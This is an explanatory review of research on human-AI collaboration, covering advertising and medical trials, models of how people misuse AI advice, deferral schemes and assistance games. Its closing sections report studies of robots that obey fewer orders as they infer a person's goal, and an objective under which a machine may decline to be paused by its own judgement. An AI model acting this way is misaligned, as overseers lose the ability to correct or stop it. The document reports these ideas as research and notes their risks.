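Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each worked online with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o, which could chat, write text and choose or generate pictures. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had, but nearly everyone with an AI partner worked it out.

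People with an AI partner each made 50% more advertisements than people with a human partner. Each human-AI team made fewer than a human team, but a human team had two people to pay. Other people rated the human-AI teams' text about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale, and their pictures slightly lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on X, where users saw them almost five million times. Overall, advertisements from the two kinds of team did equally well. Better text was associated with slightly more clicks, but the effect was too small to give the human-AI teams a clear lead.

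The advertisements made with AI were also more alike. Software converted the text of each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the text from AI teams was closer to its group's average. People who left more of the writing to the AI tended to produce better but less varied text, although this correlation does not prove that delegation was the cause. The similarity is a problem for a company that wants to test a hundred different ideas, though it may not matter to one that needs a single good advertisement.

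The Procter & Gamble experiment is consistent with this. The gap in quality between the best and worst ideas was as wide with AI as without it, but the two departments' ideas became more alike in content. Research staff had tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, a difference that disappeared when they used AI. This makes each employee more versatile, but a company that asks both departments for ideas may get much the same ones from each.

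Ju and Aral did not test people working alone or the AI working alone. Their experiment can therefore show what happens when an AI replaces a human colleague, but not whether a person with AI beats either one alone. The AI could do everything its human partner could except submit the finished advertisement, so it would have been easy to add a group in which the AI worked alone.

### Doctors with AI, and AI without doctors

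Medicine has some of the best evidence because several medical trials have also tested the AI alone. In an influential 2024 trial, 50 American doctors diagnosed complex written cases, some with only their usual reference sources and some with GPT-4 as well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a median score of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

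That last figure became famous, but it comes from a secondary analysis, and *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that the comparison was exploratory. The first trial also doesn't show that doctors gain nothing from AI. In another trial described in the same review, 92 doctors decided how to manage a patient's care. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points, though doctors using it took about two minutes longer on each case.

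Since then, AI has moved further ahead on written cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared doctors and AI systems on about 150 primary care cases. On choosing diagnostic tests, the doctors scored 66.9 out of 100 and four general-purpose models scored between 72.1 and 90.3. On choosing the first treatment, the doctors scored 61.2 and the best model 86.6. Based on the meta-analysis, gaps this large suggest that a doctor working with the best model would do worse than the model alone.

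A randomised trial from 2026 found roughly that. It is part of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests medical advice for potential harm. The cases were based on real requests from general doctors to specialists, and other doctors had rated thousands of possible actions as helpful or harmful. In the trial, 101 doctors each wrote plans for six cases. They did two without AI, two with the option of chatting with GPT-5.4, and two using anything they liked.

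The doctors did better with AI than without it, but worse than many AI systems alone. Those who used the chat averaged fewer than two rounds of messages per case, and they left many of the AI's good recommendations out of their plans. If they had included everything GPT-5.4 suggested, their plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or GPT-5.4's suggestions alone. The doctors therefore knew useful things that the AI had not mentioned.

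This is good evidence that complementarity was possible, with two reservations. The comparison is with GPT-5.4 as the doctors used it, in short chats, and the model might have done better if given the whole case and careful instructions. The automatic grading was also strict about omissions, so a doctor could lose marks for not writing down a routine follow-up visit she would have arranged anyway.

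Wu and colleagues also had AI models review each other's answers. Some of these AI teams made fewer harmful errors than the best single model, especially when a strong model did the final review and the models came from different companies. A hospital that wants a second opinion on an AI's advice can therefore get one from a doctor or another AI. This sets a higher standard for human help than the usual definition of complementarity implies, because a doctor may improve on one AI's results but still add less than a second AI would.

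In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw an AI's answer and the sources it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse with the AI's help.

Chanda and colleagues present this as a success with a safety risk. They do not compare the doctors' final score with the AI's, but the difference can be calculated from their counts. The doctors made 736 decisions, and the AI was wrong in 92 of them, so its own accuracy was 87.5%, about five points higher than the doctors achieved with its help. The questions came from existing test collections, which the AI may have seen in training, so its lead might be smaller on new patients.

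By the same counts, the doctors and the AI together could have been right in 692 of the 736 decisions, or 94%. The doctor's first answer was right in 48 of the 92 decisions that the AI got wrong, so reaching 94% would have required the doctors to keep those 48 answers and otherwise follow the AI. Instead, they gave up 17 of the 48. They also failed to switch to the right answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they had been wrong and the AI was right. These doctors knew enough to improve on the AI, but they could not reliably tell which of the two answers to keep.

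## Why do people so often make a good machine's answers worse?

People often make a good machine's answers worse by giving their own opinion too much weight. The dermatology doctors, for example, wrongly overruled the AI about twice as often as they rightly did. One reason is that people don't realise how much of what they know is already reflected in the machine's answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that even someone who knows exactly how accurate she and the AI each are can make the AI's answers worse in this way.

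They split the effect of advice into two parts:

gain from AI advice = value of its new information − cost of misusing it.

The first part is how much a perfect reasoner would gain from the advice, and the second is how far a real person falls short of that. The first part is never negative, because a perfect reasoner can ignore advice that adds nothing. People do worse with the AI than without it if they lose more by misusing the advice than a perfect reasoner could gain from it.

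### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each spot 70% of the patients who have it, and each raises a false alarm on 1% of those who don't. If only the doctor has looked and she flags a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%, because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones. If the AI also flags the patient, using unrelated evidence, the chance rises to 83%. Amin and colleagues use these figures to show how valuable independent advice can be.

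Now suppose both flags come from the same shadow on the same scan, so they always occur together. The second flag adds no information, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent evidence will believe it is 83%. This mistake of counting shared evidence twice is called **correlation neglect**.

The model applies the same idea to estimating an unknown number, such as the price of a house. The world contains many small pieces of evidence, or cues. The person averages the cues she has, and the AI averages the cues it has. The quality of each estimate is its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors, so more cues mean higher precision. The model has four ingredients:

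- t0 is the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, such as the usual price of a house in that country.
- tH is the precision of the person's own estimate.
- tA is the precision of the AI's estimate.
- L is the information overlap, the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

If loss means the average squared error, the losses are:

| Who decides | Loss |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 1/(t0 + tH) |
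| AI alone | 1/(t0 + tA) |
| Person with AI | 1/T + 2L·tA/T², where T = t0 + tH + tA |

The person with AI averages the prior knowledge, her own estimate and the AI's estimate, weighting each by its precision. This would be ideal if the three were independent, and her loss would be 1/T. But an error in a shared cue enters both her estimate and the AI's, so it doesn't average out. This adds 2L·tA/T² to her loss, a penalty that grows with the overlap and disappears when L is zero.

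### What happens as the AI improves

When t0 and tH are both 1, the person alone has a loss of 0.5, and the best arrangement then depends on the overlap and on how good the AI is.

| Overlap L | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Never | tA below about 2.56 | tA above about 2.56 |
| 0.6 | tA below 0.4 | tA from 0.4 to about 1.21 | tA above about 1.21 |
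| Above 0.75 | tA below 1 | Never | tA above 1 |

Even a weak AI helps a person if more than half of its information is new to her, but a weak AI does harm if less than half is new. With an overlap of L = 0.6 and tA = 0.2, her loss rises from 0.5 to 0.504, even though the AI has some information that she doesn't. When the overlap is above one half, the AI helps only if tA exceeds the augmentation threshold, (t0 + tH)(2L − 1).

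The AI does better without the person once tA passes the automation threshold,

[tH − 2L·t0 + √((tH − 2L·t0)² + 8L·tH·(t0 + tH))] / 4L.

Complementarity is possible only between the two thresholds. More overlap raises the first and lowers the second, until they meet at L = ½ + tH/(2(t0 + tH)), which is 0.75 in this example.

Just past the automation threshold, at L = 0.25 and tA = 3, the AI alone has a loss of 0.25. A perfect reasoner who combined the AI's advice with the person's own knowledge would have a loss of 0.245, so the person still knows something useful. The real person with the AI has a loss of 0.26. Her knowledge could reduce the AI's loss by only 0.005, but misusing the advice adds 0.015. She does far better with the AI than without it, but anyone relying on her decisions would do better to ask the AI directly.

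She gives her own estimate a fifth of the total weight when it should get about 8%. The overlap of 0.25 is a share of the AI's information, and the AI has three times as much information as she does, so it already has three quarters of what she knows. Her estimate feels like a separate opinion to her, although most of it is already in the AI's answer.

In this model, a perfect reasoner with access to the AI never does worse than the AI alone. So if only accuracy matters, and not the person's time, the only reason to leave her out is that she misuses the AI's advice.

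### Do people really count evidence twice?

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence from professionals. In its experiment, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients, sometimes with an AI's probabilities and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI had learned from X-rays alone. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

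The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, so they did not ignore the predictions. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a patient did not have a condition, but did harm when the AI was unsure or when the radiologist had already been confident that nothing was wrong. By contrast, clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' errors by about 4%, so they knew how to use it.

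Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance of ranking a patient with a condition above one without it. The AI alone scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its estimates and the radiologists' scored slightly higher, at 0.88.

The radiologists behaved most as if they were making two mistakes. They gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues show that the first mistake alone could not explain the harm, because someone who moves too little towards good advice still ends up closer to the right answer. Treating shared evidence as independent can make her overshoot the right answer. Given both mistakes, the researchers calculate that a hospital should send most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist using the AI.

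A more accurate AI can therefore be a worse partner. In the earlier example, an AI with a precision of 1.2 and an overlap of 0.6 reduces the person's loss to 0.45, while a weaker AI with a precision of 1 and no overlap reduces it to 0.33. Alex Moehring, one of the economists behind the radiology experiment, makes the same point in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* and warns that firms usually choose an AI by its score alone.

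Not everyone double-counts, though. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. An AI then judged each person "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and the participants could revise their estimates. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of estimates, one from before the advice and one from after.

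On average, people who already put the chance of "over 21" above about 62% hardly changed their estimate when the AI gave the same answer. Its agreement should have made them surer if they were treating it as independent evidence. They changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a strong opinion. A model with double-counting, of the kind that Agarwal and colleagues fitted to radiologists, predicted these revisions less well than two rival models in which people move part of the way towards a belief that fits the AI's verdict.

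The form of the advice may explain the difference. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that a face is over 21 already agrees with "more likely over 21", so that verdict gives her no obvious reason to change her estimate, whereas a probability of 90% would. Double-counting therefore explains well how experts misuse an AI's probabilities, but there is less reason to assume it when the AI gives only a verdict. The split between new information and misuse holds in both cases, because misuse includes any mistake in using advice.

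### Knowing something the AI does not

In the model, private knowledge also keeps a person useful for longer. If L stays at 0.25 and the person's precision doubles from 1 to 2, the automation threshold rises from about 2.6 to about 5.3.

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) used house prices to test how much it helps when people have information the AI lacks. An AI trained on about 12,000 other houses estimated each price from the street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The 101 participants saw the same facts, and about half also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI never had. Each participant made an estimate, saw the AI's and then gave a final one.

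| Who estimated | Average error without photograph | Average error with photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Only the people with the photograph did better with the AI than the AI did alone by a statistically significant margin, even though the AI alone was still much more accurate than they were alone. So although pairs in the meta-analysis usually did worse than the AI alone when it was the stronger partner, there are exceptions when the person has useful information that the AI lacks. However, the experiment used only 15 houses, and a company could remove the person's advantage by giving the AI the photographs.

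### Who is right when they disagree?

A hospital can count what happens when its doctors and an AI disagree, though it cannot easily measure what the doctors know that the AI doesn't. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives a simple test for cases where the AI is the stronger partner and the person never changes an answer on which both agree. In those cases, the pair achieves complementarity only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling the AI.

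If people keep the answers on which they and the AI agree, the final answers differ from the AI's only where a person overruled it. Each correct overruling adds one right answer to the AI's total and each mistaken one removes one, so people make the results worse when they overrule the AI mistakenly more often than correctly. When people are more accurate than the AI, its advice improves their results only if they are right more often than wrong when they give up their own answer for the AI's.

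Campagner and colleagues applied these tests to seven sets of clinical data. In each, the clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Overruled AI: right / wrong | Switched to AI: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
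| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Small bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

Only the last three pairings achieved complementarity, and they were the only ones in which people were more accurate than the AI. In the knee study, the radiologists did more harm than good when they overruled the AI, and they scored three percentage points lower than if they had accepted all its answers.

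In the colorectal study, the endoscopists (doctors who examine the gut with a camera) were right in 954 of the cases where they overruled the AI and wrong in 251. Because they were better than the AI to begin with, those figures show only that the pair beat the weaker partner. Whether the AI helped the endoscopists depends mainly on the cases where they switched to its answer, and they were right in 827 of those and wrong in 540. They also sometimes abandoned an answer that they and the AI had both given, which improved the result 245 times and spoiled it 173 times.

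In the four failures, clinicians seem to have corrected the AI too often and in the wrong places. The radiologists in the knee study kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements, or 87%, and clinicians in the other three kept theirs in 68% to 74%. When they switched to the AI's answer, it was usually right. Campagner and colleagues describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest nearly the opposite.

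These figures need some caution because five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may differ from a real system's. The gap for small bowel lesions, 336 against 350, could also be due to chance. And a doctor can't use the test to identify which of her disagreements with the AI are mistaken. But a hospital that eventually learns the true diagnoses could use it to find out whether letting doctors overrule an AI helps patients.

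### Could a better rule for combining answers solve the problem?

A hospital that tries to avoid human misjudgement by giving the final choice to a formula, such as following whichever partner is more confident, can still end up with worse decisions. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for turning both partners' probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes do worse than the less accurate partner, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This is true even when both partners are calibrated, meaning that when one of them gives a 90% chance of "yes", the answer is "yes" 90% of the time.

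An invented set of 120 cases shows how this can happen.

| Cases | Person's chance of "yes" | AI's chance of "yes" | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | All yes |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | All no |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | All no |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 8 yes, 2 no |

In one example, a person and an AI are both perfectly calibrated. The person puts the chance of "yes" at 90% in 100 cases, 90 of which are "yes", and at 40% in the other 20, 8 of which are "yes". The AI's totals are the same. Each alone is right in 102 of the 120 cases. Following the more confident partner gives only 92 right answers, because the more confident one is wrong every time they disagree. Averaging their probabilities also gives 92.

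Pairs can still succeed in many settings. The theorem rules out only a guarantee based on the two probabilities alone, and Peng and colleagues suggest several ways round it. One is to collect records of both partners' predictions and the true answers. In the example, the records would show that the true answer was "no" whenever the partners disagreed, and a rule that used this fact would get 112 cases right. Another is to find partners whose errors are independent, though nobody can guarantee that when both look at the same scan. A hospital can also let one partner decide everything unless the other is completely certain. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the remaining 5% may be the cases in which the two disagree.

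Records don't help if the partners make the same mistakes. If the person is wrong whenever the AI is wrong, no method of choosing between their answers can beat the AI. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, consider every rule that combines the partners' answers using how confident each one is, and conclude that none can beat the better partner when the correlation between their errors is above a certain level.

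They checked this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model. The 2,153 pairings below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, while the 1,847 above it gained 0.3%, which could be chance. Gains were also larger when one partner was much better than the other at recognizing which of its own answers were right.

The exact threshold is less reliable than the general pattern. Guo and colleagues derive it for partners who do little better than guessing. They give a threshold of 0.8 for two partners who are each right 80% of the time, but their formula gives 3.2, and a correlation can't be higher than 1. The result also applies only to combining the partners' finished answers, not to conversation between them.

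### What if the overlap changes, or the person learns?

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. That conclusion depends on how much information the AI can reach. They assume that a better AI draws more cues from the same pool, so the share of its cues that the person already has stays roughly constant. Similarly, if a quarter of the cards in a deck are red, about a quarter of any large hand will be red.

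This cannot continue forever. With L = 0.25 and tH = 1, the AI has all the person's information once its precision reaches 4, so even a perfect reasoner could add nothing. Beyond that point, the overlap must fall as the AI learns more, but this doesn't help the person because she has no private knowledge left.

The AI may also run out of information before it reaches the automation threshold of 2.56. Suppose that all the information the AI can reach has a total precision of 2, and that the person has a quarter of it. Half of her own knowledge then comes from sources closed to the AI, such as talking to the patient. The AI can never reach the threshold, so the pair remains the best option however good the software becomes. Automation is therefore unavoidable in this model only if the AI's sources are rich enough. A hospital could change this result by letting an AI listen to consultations,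 even if the AI's reasoning didn't improve.

The model also treats each decision as a single exchange, in which the AI gives one estimate and the person responds. In a conversation, the person could ask what the AI based its answer on and so discover some of the overlap. It is hard to say how well people do this, because generative AI, unlike a system that gives a probability, has no natural standard of ideal reasoning to compare people with, as a researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy noted.

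Another assumption is that the person's precision stays the same, but it may fall. Gérard Cachon, who studies business operations at Wharton, argues that workers have less reason to check an AI carefully as its mistakes become rarer, so employers must pay more to keep them attentive. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* adds that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. If attention drops, the person contributes less as the AI improves, and the automation threshold falls.

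However, people may learn. Amin and colleagues don't account for this, though they expect that training people to recognise shared evidence would raise the automation threshold. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs across 117,063 scans. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off.

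The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. The rejection rate would fall in both cases, and the study had no independent record of which patients really had clots. Patient death rates hardly changed after the AI was introduced. Even after years of use, some radiologists still rejected half of its flags, while others accepted nearly all.

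Follow-up scans provide a partial check, although only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag, neither a radiologist nor the AI found a clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. Some of the original diagnoses were probably false alarms, but treatment may have dissolved some real clots in the meantime.

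## How can an AI system be built to cooperate?

In most of the systems described so far, the AI gives advice and a person decides whether to accept it. This works badly when people can't tell good advice from bad. A designer can avoid that problem by arranging the work differently, sometimes without changing the AI.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The AI suggests an answer and the person decides | The person knowing when to follow the AI |
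| Fixed division | Each partner always does the same part of the task | The designer knowing who is better at which part |
| Deferral | The AI answers some cases and passes the rest to a person | The system predicting where the person will do better |
| Independent answers | Both answer separately and a rule combines the answers | The partners making different mistakes |

A fixed division of work between a person and an AI suits tasks that separate cleanly into parts, but it can go out of date if the AI improves at the person's part. Researchers have hardly tested this approach.

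Advice may also work better than most experiments suggest. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that only 10 of the 74 studies in the MIT meta-analysis had conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. Human–AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone when people saw the AI's explanations but not the right answers (g = −0.31), and better when they saw both (g = 0.3). That gain comes from only 24 results and could be due to chance, and no study randomly varied whether people got the answers. Still, an explanation is probably more useful to someone who can find out how often the AI's explanations go with correct answers.

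### Passing on the cases that suit a person

The screening software that reports clearly normal mammograms and leaves the rest to radiologists is a simple form of **deferral**. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the idea to research in the 1950s on programs that could decline to answer. More recent systems also estimate how well the person would do. To get as many cases right as possible, the AI should pass on case x when

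P(person is right on x) ≥ P(AI's best answer is right on x).

Suppose an AI is 60% sure of a diagnosis. It should pass the scan to radiologists if they get 85% of similar scans right, but make the diagnosis itself if they get only half right.

This rule doesn't account for the radiologist's time. A hospital could add a margin, so that the AI hands a scan to the radiologist only if the radiologist is more likely to be right by, say, ten percentage points. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses this kind of threshold to stop a system from deferring too often.

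An AI that will share the work should also learn different things from one that will work alone. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag show that training the AI first and adding a rule for when to defer to a human afterwards can be a mistake, because the AI is then trained to reduce errors on cases it will never have to answer. Suppose half of a hospital's scans are of children. A simple model can learn to read all the scans with 80% accuracy, or to read adults' scans with 95% accuracy and children's with 50%. If the model works alone, the general version is better, because the adult-focused version averages 72.5%. But if a human specialist reads the children's scans with 90% accuracy, the hospital's overall accuracy is 92.5% with the adult-focused version and 85% with the general one.

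Predicting how well the person will do is harder, partly because people get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system tracks a person's recent results and passes on fewer cases when those results get worse. It beat ordinary deferral at classifying photographs, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech, but these tests used simulated people. The system also gets feedback on the person's accuracy only for cases it has passed on, and in a screening clinic that feedback could take months.

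Deferral cannot produce a right answer that neither partner would have given. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a scheme that only picks between the partners' answers cannot beat a perfect judge who always picks the better one. It can still be more accurate on average than either partner, which is all that complementarity normally requires. Numerical estimates leave more room for improvement than yes-or-no answers because they can be averaged. If a house is worth £300,000 and the person estimates £280,000 while the AI estimates £330,000, the average is £305,000, which is closer than either estimate.

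### Keeping the answers separate

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

The researchers used 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. They used answers people had given without AI to work out what would have happened under the new arrangement. This arrangement was more accurate than AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

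The gain came from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while the tiebreaker chose it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the advised people did better, rejecting its answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the tiebreaker. But in 100 typical cases, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in only 13. By these figures, advised people would settle 17 or 18 of the 34 disagreements correctly, and the tiebreaker about 21.

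Whether this arrangement also beats the AI alone depends on how good the people are. The AI's answer loses only when two people independently agree against it, so their agreement has to be more reliable than the AI. On a yes-or-no question, if each person is right with probability p and all the mistakes are independent, two people who agree are right with probability

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

If p is 0.8, the limit is about 94%. The arrangement would therefore improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time but do worse than one that is right 97% of the time. If people tend to miss the same faint shadows, their agreement is less reliable and the limit is lower. In one of the datasets, people correctly judged whether hotel reviews were fake only 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI, so a human tiebreaker was little better than chance.

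The arrangement needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. This is extra work for a clinic where one doctor decides with an AI's help, but it could save work in breast screening programmes where two radiologists read every scan. It might also be a good use of senior staff. When one of the best performers broke the ties, results for the weakest third of participants were 17 points better than with AI advice.

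The comparison favours the new arrangement somewhat, because it sets two people and an AI against one person and an AI. Berger and colleagues did not test having a second person review the cases in which an advised person and the AI disagree, so some of the gain may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the answers separate. Real tiebreakers might also behave differently if they knew a case was in dispute.

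### A goal that only the person knows

These arrangements work when the question is already clear. People often ask an AI for something vaguer, such as help planning a holiday or improving a report, and the AI then has to find out what they want.

In an **assistance game**, a person and a machine share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a general version of the game in which the machine's reward is exactly the person's reward. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should therefore learn to bring her coffee, not to get coffee for itself. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the four researchers, has since argued that the approach could help people control AI far more capable than they are.

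Since the machine isn't told the goal, it can do better by watching and asking. The person also has a reason to teach it, even if she loses a little by doing so. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items of office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips. The robot would probably infer that she strongly preferred them and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but a robot that infers she values both about equally will make 50 of each, worth 50.

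A machine can use the same reasoning to decide when to ask. Suppose it must choose between two options, one worth 1 to the person and the other worth 0, and asking her takes time and trouble equivalent to a loss of 0.1. If the machine is 60% confident which option is better, acting at once is worth 0.6 on average. Asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it asks. At 95% confidence, acting at once is worth 0.95, so it goes ahead. Both behaviors follow from the same calculation, so designers don't have to program them separately.

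In this example the machine stops asking at 90% confidence, but that threshold falls if the person makes mistakes. If she picks the right option only 85% of the time, asking is worth 0.75, so a machine that is 80% confident should act without asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) concludes more generally that a cooperative machine has reason to defer to a person when it is unsure what she wants and expects her to choose well. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

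### Consultation lasts only while the uncertainty does

A machine built this way will consult its user less as it learns what she wants. In simulations in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a robot obeyed fewer orders as it learned the person's goal, until it followed only the orders that served that goal best. A robot with a correct model of the person should on average do at least as well as one that always obeys, because people sometimes give orders that don't get them what they want.

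This approach is risky because the robot's model of the person may be wrong. When the model left out something the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Including things that didn't matter to the person made the robot obey more. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers err on the side of obedience while models of people are still poor.

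An assistance game thus protects the person's goals but doesn't guarantee her a role in the work. She has a role because she knows something the machine needs, much as private information kept people useful in the model of AI advice. The machine may have to keep consulting her if her wishes change or new situations keep arising, but she should expect few questions if she wants the same report every month.

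The penalty for asking a question matters too, and it rises when one person supervises many agents, as Anthropic's staff do. If questions compete for her attention and the penalty for each is 0.3 instead of 0.1, an agent in the earlier example should stop asking once it is 70% confident. The agents would then consult her less, even though they knew no more about what she wanted.

### Do people's choices show what they want?

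Assistance games often rely on people's behaviour as evidence of their goals. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that behaviour is poor evidence. Researchers commonly assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes, such as misjudging very small and very large probabilities. A machine that ignores these mistakes may treat them as what the person wants.

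Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that shows why it is difficult for a machine to learn a person's goals and mistakes together. Any behaviour that fits a person who pursues her goals sensibly also fits someone who wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it. Preferring the simpler explanation does not rule out the absurd one, so the machine needs some assumptions about people that it cannot get from watching them.

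*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises two further problems. Choices are reliable evidence only about situations people actually face, so they are a poor guide to emergencies. People also choose things that are bad for them.

Written instructions aren't clearly better than past choices at showing an AI what a person wants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 Americans made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them. An AI that saw a person's earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of her later ones, compared with 71% for an AI that saw her instructions. Just two past choices were as useful as the instructions. Instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the full set of choices, so the problem was mostly that people found it hard to put their preferences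 into words. Participants also did no better than chance at picking which of the two AIs would represent them more accurately.

This is encouraging for an assistant that only has to do what its user would have done. But the objection about mistakes remains, because an AI that copied a person's mistakes would also score well.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow standards that the people affected negotiate for each role, such as that of an assistant. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that a machine should preserve people's ability to pursue their goals, whatever those are. In simple models, such a machine offers people a manageable number of options and makes binding commitments so that they can plan around it. It usually lets people pause it, unless it predicts that the pause would take too much power from others who rely on it.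 That exception relies on the machine's judgement, so this goal, like an assistance game, can go wrong if the machine's model of people is wrong.

### Training with people in view

An AI system can share a person's goal and still cooperate poorly if it expects the person to behave like another machine. Carroll and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves played very well together but coordinated poorly with people, who didn't share their habits. Agents trained with a model of human play did better with people.

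*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. Its assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. It predicts which blocks the player wants and what she will do next, then searches for the actions that would help most. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

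To train the assistant, the researchers needed simulated players that behaved like real ones. A simulated player that had learned only to build efficiently finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. One that had learned only to imitate recorded players finished 9%. The researchers used a version that combined imitation with planning, which finished 26%.

Real players then built the same house alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with the human expert. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often inferred the mistake and removed the other misplaced blocks.

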